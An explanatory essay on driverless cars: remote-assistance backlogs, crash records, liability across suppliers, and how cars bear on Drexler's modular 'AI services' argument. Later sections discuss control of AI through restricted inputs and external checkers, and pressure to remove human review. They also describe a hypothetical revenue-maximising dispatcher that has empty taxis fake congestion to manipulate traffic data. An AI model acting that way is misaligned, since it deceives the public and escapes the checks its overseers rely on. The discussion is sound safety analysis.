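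Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 30 assistants each need 20 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 90 a minute. On a normal day they receive 45 a minute and nobody waits long. During a power cut they receive 120 a minute, and the queue grows by 30 cars a minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next to join the queue will wait more than three minutes in the middle of a junction. Even if requests then fall back to 45 a minute, the assistants need almost seven minutes to clear the queue.

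Hiring more assistants would help, but a company can't keep enough of them on duty for an event that makes every car request help at once. It is better for the operator to notify the fleet that a district has no power, so that cars there no longer need to request help at each light. After the outage, Waymo said it would give its cars this kind of information so that they could cross junctions without working lights more decisively. The operator could also set the route planner to avoid the district, as it would during a fire.

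California's 30-second limit applies to calls from emergency officials, not to questions from cars, so it would not have prevented the queue. Both are likely to increase in a large power cut. The state requires companies to monitor each car's connection, have a redundant network, and describe what the car does if the link fails. But the main problem in San Francisco was that there were too few people to answer. The UK's paper suggests possible new requirements for how a system behaves when it expects remote support and doesn't get it. These would cover slow answers as well as broken links.

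### What records the modules leave

California requires a driverless car to record its sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision. The company must keep the data for three years, in a read-only format that investigators can retrieve with a commercially available tool. Thirty seconds is long enough to cover a crash like the one in Tempe, where the system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact.

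A recording of the 30 seconds before a collision is too short to explain many routing errors. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 830 metres in that time, so it may have passed the first sign for a closure before the recording begins. The planner may have chosen the freeway ten minutes earlier. If the car enters a closed lane without hitting anything, there is no pre-collision recording. To investigate a case like the one on Route 101, the DMV needs other records from the company.

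In a modular car, these could include:

| Part | Useful record | What an investigator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic model | Travel times and closures sent to the car, with the time of each | Whether anyone had reported the closure |
| HD map | Version, and the date of the last change to that road | Whether the map was out of date |
| Route planner | Chosen route, costs and prohibited roads | Why the car took the freeway |
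| Perception and prediction | Detected objects and their expected paths | Whether the car detected the cones |
| Motion planning | Candidate trajectories and their scores | Why the car drove between them |
| Runtime checker | Accepted and rejected trajectories | Whether a safeguard failed |
| Vehicle controller | Commands and measured movement | Whether the car followed its trajectory |
| Remote assistance | Questions, images and answers | Whether a person gave wrong information |

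An investigator could use these records to trace the car's error at the cones back to the module that failed. If the car detected the cones and still drove between them, a better closure feed would only hide the fault until the next unreported closure.

An end-to-end car can have the first three records and the last two, since the route, the map data, the vehicle's movements and any remote advice still pass through identifiable channels. If a checker tests the car's trajectories, it leaves a record too. But the network may have no detected objects or candidate trajectories to save. The investigator can remove the cones from the recorded images, run the network on them again and see whether the trajectory changes. This may show that the cones affected the trajectory without explaining why the car didn't act on their meaning.

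### Who pays when several companies built the car?

Suppose a city has just lowered the speed limit on a street to 50 km/h, but the map supplier still lists it as 80. A parked van hides the new sign from a driverless car's cameras. The car drives at 80 and hits a pedestrian it would have avoided at 50. Three different companies made the map, the driving software and the car, and a fourth runs the taxi service.

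Separate modules can make it easier to assign responsibility. If a car used an outdated speed limit, the logs would show that the map was wrong and that the perception module had detected no sign. If the contract required the map supplier to correct speed limits within a day of an official change, and the city had published this one a month earlier, the supplier clearly failed to meet that requirement. With a single network trained for all these tasks, it would be much harder to tell whether the map was wrong or the network had misused it.

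The same division can also leave nobody responsible. The map supplier can argue that its contract required the driving company to check the speed limit against signs. The driving company can argue that its software used the map correctly when no sign was visible, and the carmaker that the brakes worked perfectly. All three claims may be true. After the Tempe crash, involving a Volvo with Uber's driving system, prosecutors did not criminally charge Uber. The operator, who had the least influence over the design, pleaded guilty to endangerment.

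The two views are compatible because they concern different questions. Good records at the boundaries between modules help experts find out what went wrong, but they don't determine who owes the pedestrian money. If she has to prove which of four companies made the decisive mistake, she needs engineers, access to four sets of records and several years. It would be fairer for one company to pay her first and argue with its suppliers afterwards.

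California's DMV requires the manufacturer to show, through insurance, a bond or its own funds, that it can pay damages for collisions its driverless cars cause. Under new rules now in effect, the police can also issue the manufacturer a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, whoever supplied the map. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and can also cover services such as the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them.

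The company that pays then has to recover its costs from whoever was at fault, and the modules' records can help it show who that was. If the map supplier overwrites each version of its map with the next, the carmaker may be unable to prove that the map gave the wrong speed limit on the day of the crash. The UK's concern that companies might withhold information also applies here, since a supplier has little reason to volunteer a log that would make it liable. A carmaker can protect itself by saving every speed limit the car receives, with its source and time, before the car acts on it.

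## Does the driverless car show that capable AI can be built from bounded parts?

Separate parts handle some of a driverless car's work, so a regulator can ban the car from freeways and an investigator can trace a bad speed limit to the map. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argues that developers can build far more capable AI in a similar way.

Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, expects advanced AI to be a growing collection of services. He was arguing against the common picture of a single system that can learn any task, improves itself and pursues long-term goals in the world. A service performs a task for a client, such as translating a text, with limited time and computing power. Some services would help develop new ones, so the collection could eventually do anything people can do, and do it better, without any one system having all those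 abilities.

### How Drexler uses cars

A self-driving car that talks to its passengers would need components for vision, planning, speech recognition and working out what a passenger means. Drexler observes that engineers build such systems from components. He thinks that imagining one all-purpose mind and then asking how anyone could divide it gives a misleading idea of how developers work.

Drexler uses driverless cars mainly to make a point about learning. The cars send data from their driving to a central developer, which trains and tests new software for all of them. Discussions of AI often assume instead that a machine learns from its own experience, as a person does. Drexler argues that a car that learned only from its own driving could not compete in performance or safety.

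He also accepts end-to-end training for particular jobs within a larger system, but doubts it would be a good way to train one network for everything from driving to witty conversation. A driving system can also benefit from knowledge gained elsewhere. Children often chase balls in playgrounds but seldom across roads, so a component that has learned about people in many settings may predict a child's movements better than one trained only on traffic.

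Other examples concern limits on what a system can do. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers, and Drexler expects that an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path, because developers who care about cost will leave out abilities the task doesn't need. This prediction has held up poorly. In the *AutoAgent0* experiments, a vision-language model chose manoeuvres for a stuck car, and general models of that kind can usually translate too.

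### The arithmetic of pooled experience

Suppose a certain dangerous situation occurs, on average, once in 10 million miles. A car that drives 15,000 miles a year would encounter it about once every 667 years, and has about a 2% chance of encountering it in a 15-year life. Ten thousand such cars drive 150 million miles a year, so together they would encounter it about 15 times a year, or once every 24 days.

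Drexler gives the general rule that N cars gather the same amount of experience in 1/N of the time. Each car's share of the training cost also falls to 1/N, because they can all download the result. If training costs $100 million, the figures are:

| Cars | Average wait for the situation | Training cost per car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 667 years | $100 million |
| 100 | 6.7 years | $1 million |
| 10,000 | 24 days | $10,000 |
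| 1,000,000 | 6 hours | $100 |

These waiting times are for a single example. If the developer needs 100 examples, even 10,000 cars will take almost seven years to collect them, so simulation still matters. The cars also have to drive in the right places, since 10,000 cars in Phoenix won't provide much data on snow.

Drexler adds that if developers promptly correct the cause of each new error, a car in a fleet of N cars has at most a 1/N chance of encountering that error, because the others get the correction after one car meets the problem. But if the correction takes 90 days, the fleet in this example will meet the same situation three or four more times before the cars receive it.

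Sharing software also means that one faulty release can reach every car. Suppose 10,000 cars each learn separately and 1% pick up a dangerous habit, so about 100 cars are dangerous at any time. In a second fleet of the same size, all the cars run the same release, and 1% of releases contain a dangerous fault. The average is still 100 dangerous cars, but usually there are none and occasionally there are 10,000. If the fault causes an incident once in a million miles, a fleet running the faulty release will have one about every two and a half days until somebody intervenes.

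Central testing and staged releases reduce this risk, but neither helps much with a fault too rare to appear before the full release. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists correlated failures, such as someone hacking a fleet of drones, among the worries that may slow adoption of autonomous systems.

### Competence without learning

The driverless car could support three claims: that a system can do its job without learning at the same time, that broad ability can come from narrow parts, and that separate parts leave people places to intervene. A design can fit one of these claims without fitting the others. For example, a single large network can have frozen weights, so it doesn't learn as it runs, and a car with twenty modules could let all of them learn on the road.

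Driverless cars are strong evidence that a capable system need not learn while it operates, because a released network drives through city traffic with frozen weights. Drexler compares such a network to an expert who can no longer form long-term memories but still solves difficult problems.

A system's behaviour can still change after its weights are fixed. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah points out that a trained system may plan and gather information while it runs, particularly if it has a memory outside the network. It could read about a subject until it had a dangerous plan that was likely to succeed, without having to try the plan and fail first.

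A driverless car can change its behavior in small ways without any change to its weights, as when a new closure in the map makes it take a different road. This is fairly safe because the map contains only information about roads. Freezing the weights would be a much weaker safeguard for a system that could read anything and keep notes.

### Narrow parts and larger networks

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who discussed these ideas with Drexler, sums up his objection as a dilemma in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). More powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified system.

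Ngo has no objection to modules that a system develops through training, but he doubts that people understand thinking well enough to specify the best modules and interfaces themselves. For example, while writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He can't see how one service would hold that understanding and pass it to another service that wrote the comments.

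Shah expects the better design to depend on resources. A structured system usually performs better when there is little data and computing power. He expects an integrated system to overtake it in situations like those seen in training, if the model is large enough and has enough data and computing power. This would happen later for harder tasks, so people would keep using structured systems for the most complex work of the day. He agrees with Drexler that structured systems should cope better with unfamiliar situations.

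The car industry's development largely fits Shah's argument. Boss won its race in 2007 with three separate planners. Tesla has since moved most of the driving into one network, and Waymo has replaced many small models with fewer, larger ones. Ngo had already noted in 2019 that end-to-end training was beating other approaches on simpler tasks.

One reviewer of Drexler's report proposed driverless cars as a test of his view of modularity. The reviewer expected a driverless car to contain more than ten independently trained machine-learning modules if Drexler was right, and fewer than ten if he was wrong. Tesla's network counts against Drexler on this test. Waymo's design probably does too, because Waymo trains its main components together.

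Ten is an arbitrary number, and the test ignores parts that don't learn, such as a conventional route planner or controller, which still make the car easier to build and inspect. But developers have removed most boundaries in the part of driving that involves interpreting and responding to other people's behaviour. That part is also the most like the work people want more general AI to do.

### Drexler's later view

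Drexler revisited his report four years later, after GPT-4 was released. He acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas a single language model could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He thought this weakened, significantly but not decisively, his argument that an all-purpose agent would be more complex to build. He also thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had believed, and that somebody would probably build them.

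He nevertheless thought the services model fitted reality quite well. Companies adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and instructions, which can make the models cheaper and more reliable. General ability can therefore make specialised services easier to produce. Waymo similarly uses large models to train the smaller ones that run in its cars.

This revision preserves the idea of services but weakens one of its safety advantages. Drexler wants independent systems to criticise each other's proposals, which works only if they make different mistakes. If the proposer and the critic both come from the same general model, they may miss the same pedestrian. Drexler suggests that developers can make such models more diverse through training and prompting, but developers would still have to measure whether the models' errors had become independent.

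### The pressure to remove people

Branwen was responding partly to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had used Google Maps as a model for safe AI. Google Maps scores several routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. Karnofsky called this a tool, whereas an agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result.

Branwen replies that people want to arrive without driving more than they want good directions. On this view, customers will prefer a driverless car, which also does the driving, to Google Maps unless the car is considerably worse in some other way. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, likewise says that AI companies are building agents because their users want them.

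People also slow a system down. If a person accounts for half the time each decision takes, faster software can at most double the speed. Waymo ran into this problem during the San Francisco power cut and responded by making its cars less dependent on remote assistants. Ngo expects companies to face the same pressure to depend less on their chief executives once those executives can no longer improve on an AI's advice.

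Drexler accepts this argument for tactical decisions, where speed matters. He thinks people have much less reason to hand over strategic decisions, because the stakes are higher and there is time to consider advice. The usual division of driving supports him to some extent, since the car handles the traffic while the passenger chooses the destination. But Tesla has moved some routing into its driving network, and taxi fleets can automate dispatching, though neither is needed for fast reactions. People may give up decisions simply for convenience, even when they have plenty of time to make them.

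Drexler's argument about control is more convincing. He points out that people can limit an opaque component by controlling what information it receives, what it remembers and how much computing power it gets. California didn't need to understand Waymo's neural networks to take Waymo's cars off the freeways. Shah replies that as services become more integrated, it will be harder to work out what information each one has. This is already true of cars whose modules exchange latent features, although an operator can still restrict the route or reject a trajectory. If the network can choose its own detours, the operator also needs a check outside the network to enforce a road ban.

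### When services act together

Drexler describes self-driving cars as agents, so they aren't evidence that capable AI can be built without agents. They do show that an agent can have a limited task. A trip to the hospital ends on arrival, and the car gains nothing by collecting money or computing power for later use.

Drexler concedes that limited services working together could develop unintended and risky agent-like behaviour, and that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents. Ngo is particularly concerned about a service that directs the others, because it would need broad knowledge and might have to carry out long-term plans.

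Suppose a taxi company trains a dispatching service to maximise the whole fleet's revenue over a year. The dispatcher might learn that if a few empty taxis crawl along the road from B to D, the public traffic map shows congestion and other drivers go through C. The empty taxis could then leave the road clear for taxis with paying passengers. Testing the cars and the traffic model separately would not reveal the problem, because the cars would have driven safely and the model would have reported real speeds. The problem comes from giving the dispatcher both a long-term goal and control over the cars that supply the traffic data.

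Wei Dai, who has written widely on AI safety, asked why somebody in a hurry wouldn't connect a planning service directly to one that carries out plans. Shah answered that the combination would still offer a chance to inspect the plan before anyone acted on it. Driverless cars offer the same chance if they produce a trajectory that a checker can reject. In both cases, somebody has to keep the check in place even when it causes delays.

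### How driving differs from open-ended work

Driving suits pooled learning because millions of trips involve similar problems. Many failures are easy to recognise, such as a collision or a car in a closed lane, and the car can often stop if it can't continue. A company that asks AI to cure a disease doesn't have thousands of attempts at the same project to learn from, and it may not find out for years whether an early decision was wrong.

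In *Book Review*, his discussion of Drexler's report, Scott Alexander asks how services would handle tasks with few past examples, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack. According to Alexander, Drexler agrees that such work may require broad knowledge and learning "on the fly", but says that a system doing it could still be a service. That may be right, but such a system would not keep learning separate from acting, and that separation is the feature for which cars provide the best evidence.

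Drexler would have people divide a project such as curing cancer into smaller goals they can check. The reviewer who proposed the ten-module test guessed that this might delay a cure by hours or by months compared with leaving the whole project to an agent. Many people would accept that delay. Dividing such a project is harder than dividing the work of driving, though, because researchers may discover halfway through that they have been working on the wrong problem, while a route planner works from a destination the passenger has already chosen.

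Alexander also reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano worries that AI will be better at pursuing measurable goals, such as profit, than vague ones, such as giving customers something of real value. Much of driving is measurable, but a car can obey every rule and still make cyclists nervous.

Driving is most like open-ended work when a car has to figure out what people are trying to do, for example when police are slowing traffic or workers have just moved their cones. Cars get much less practice at this than at staying in a lane, and companies still use remote assistants for some of these cases.
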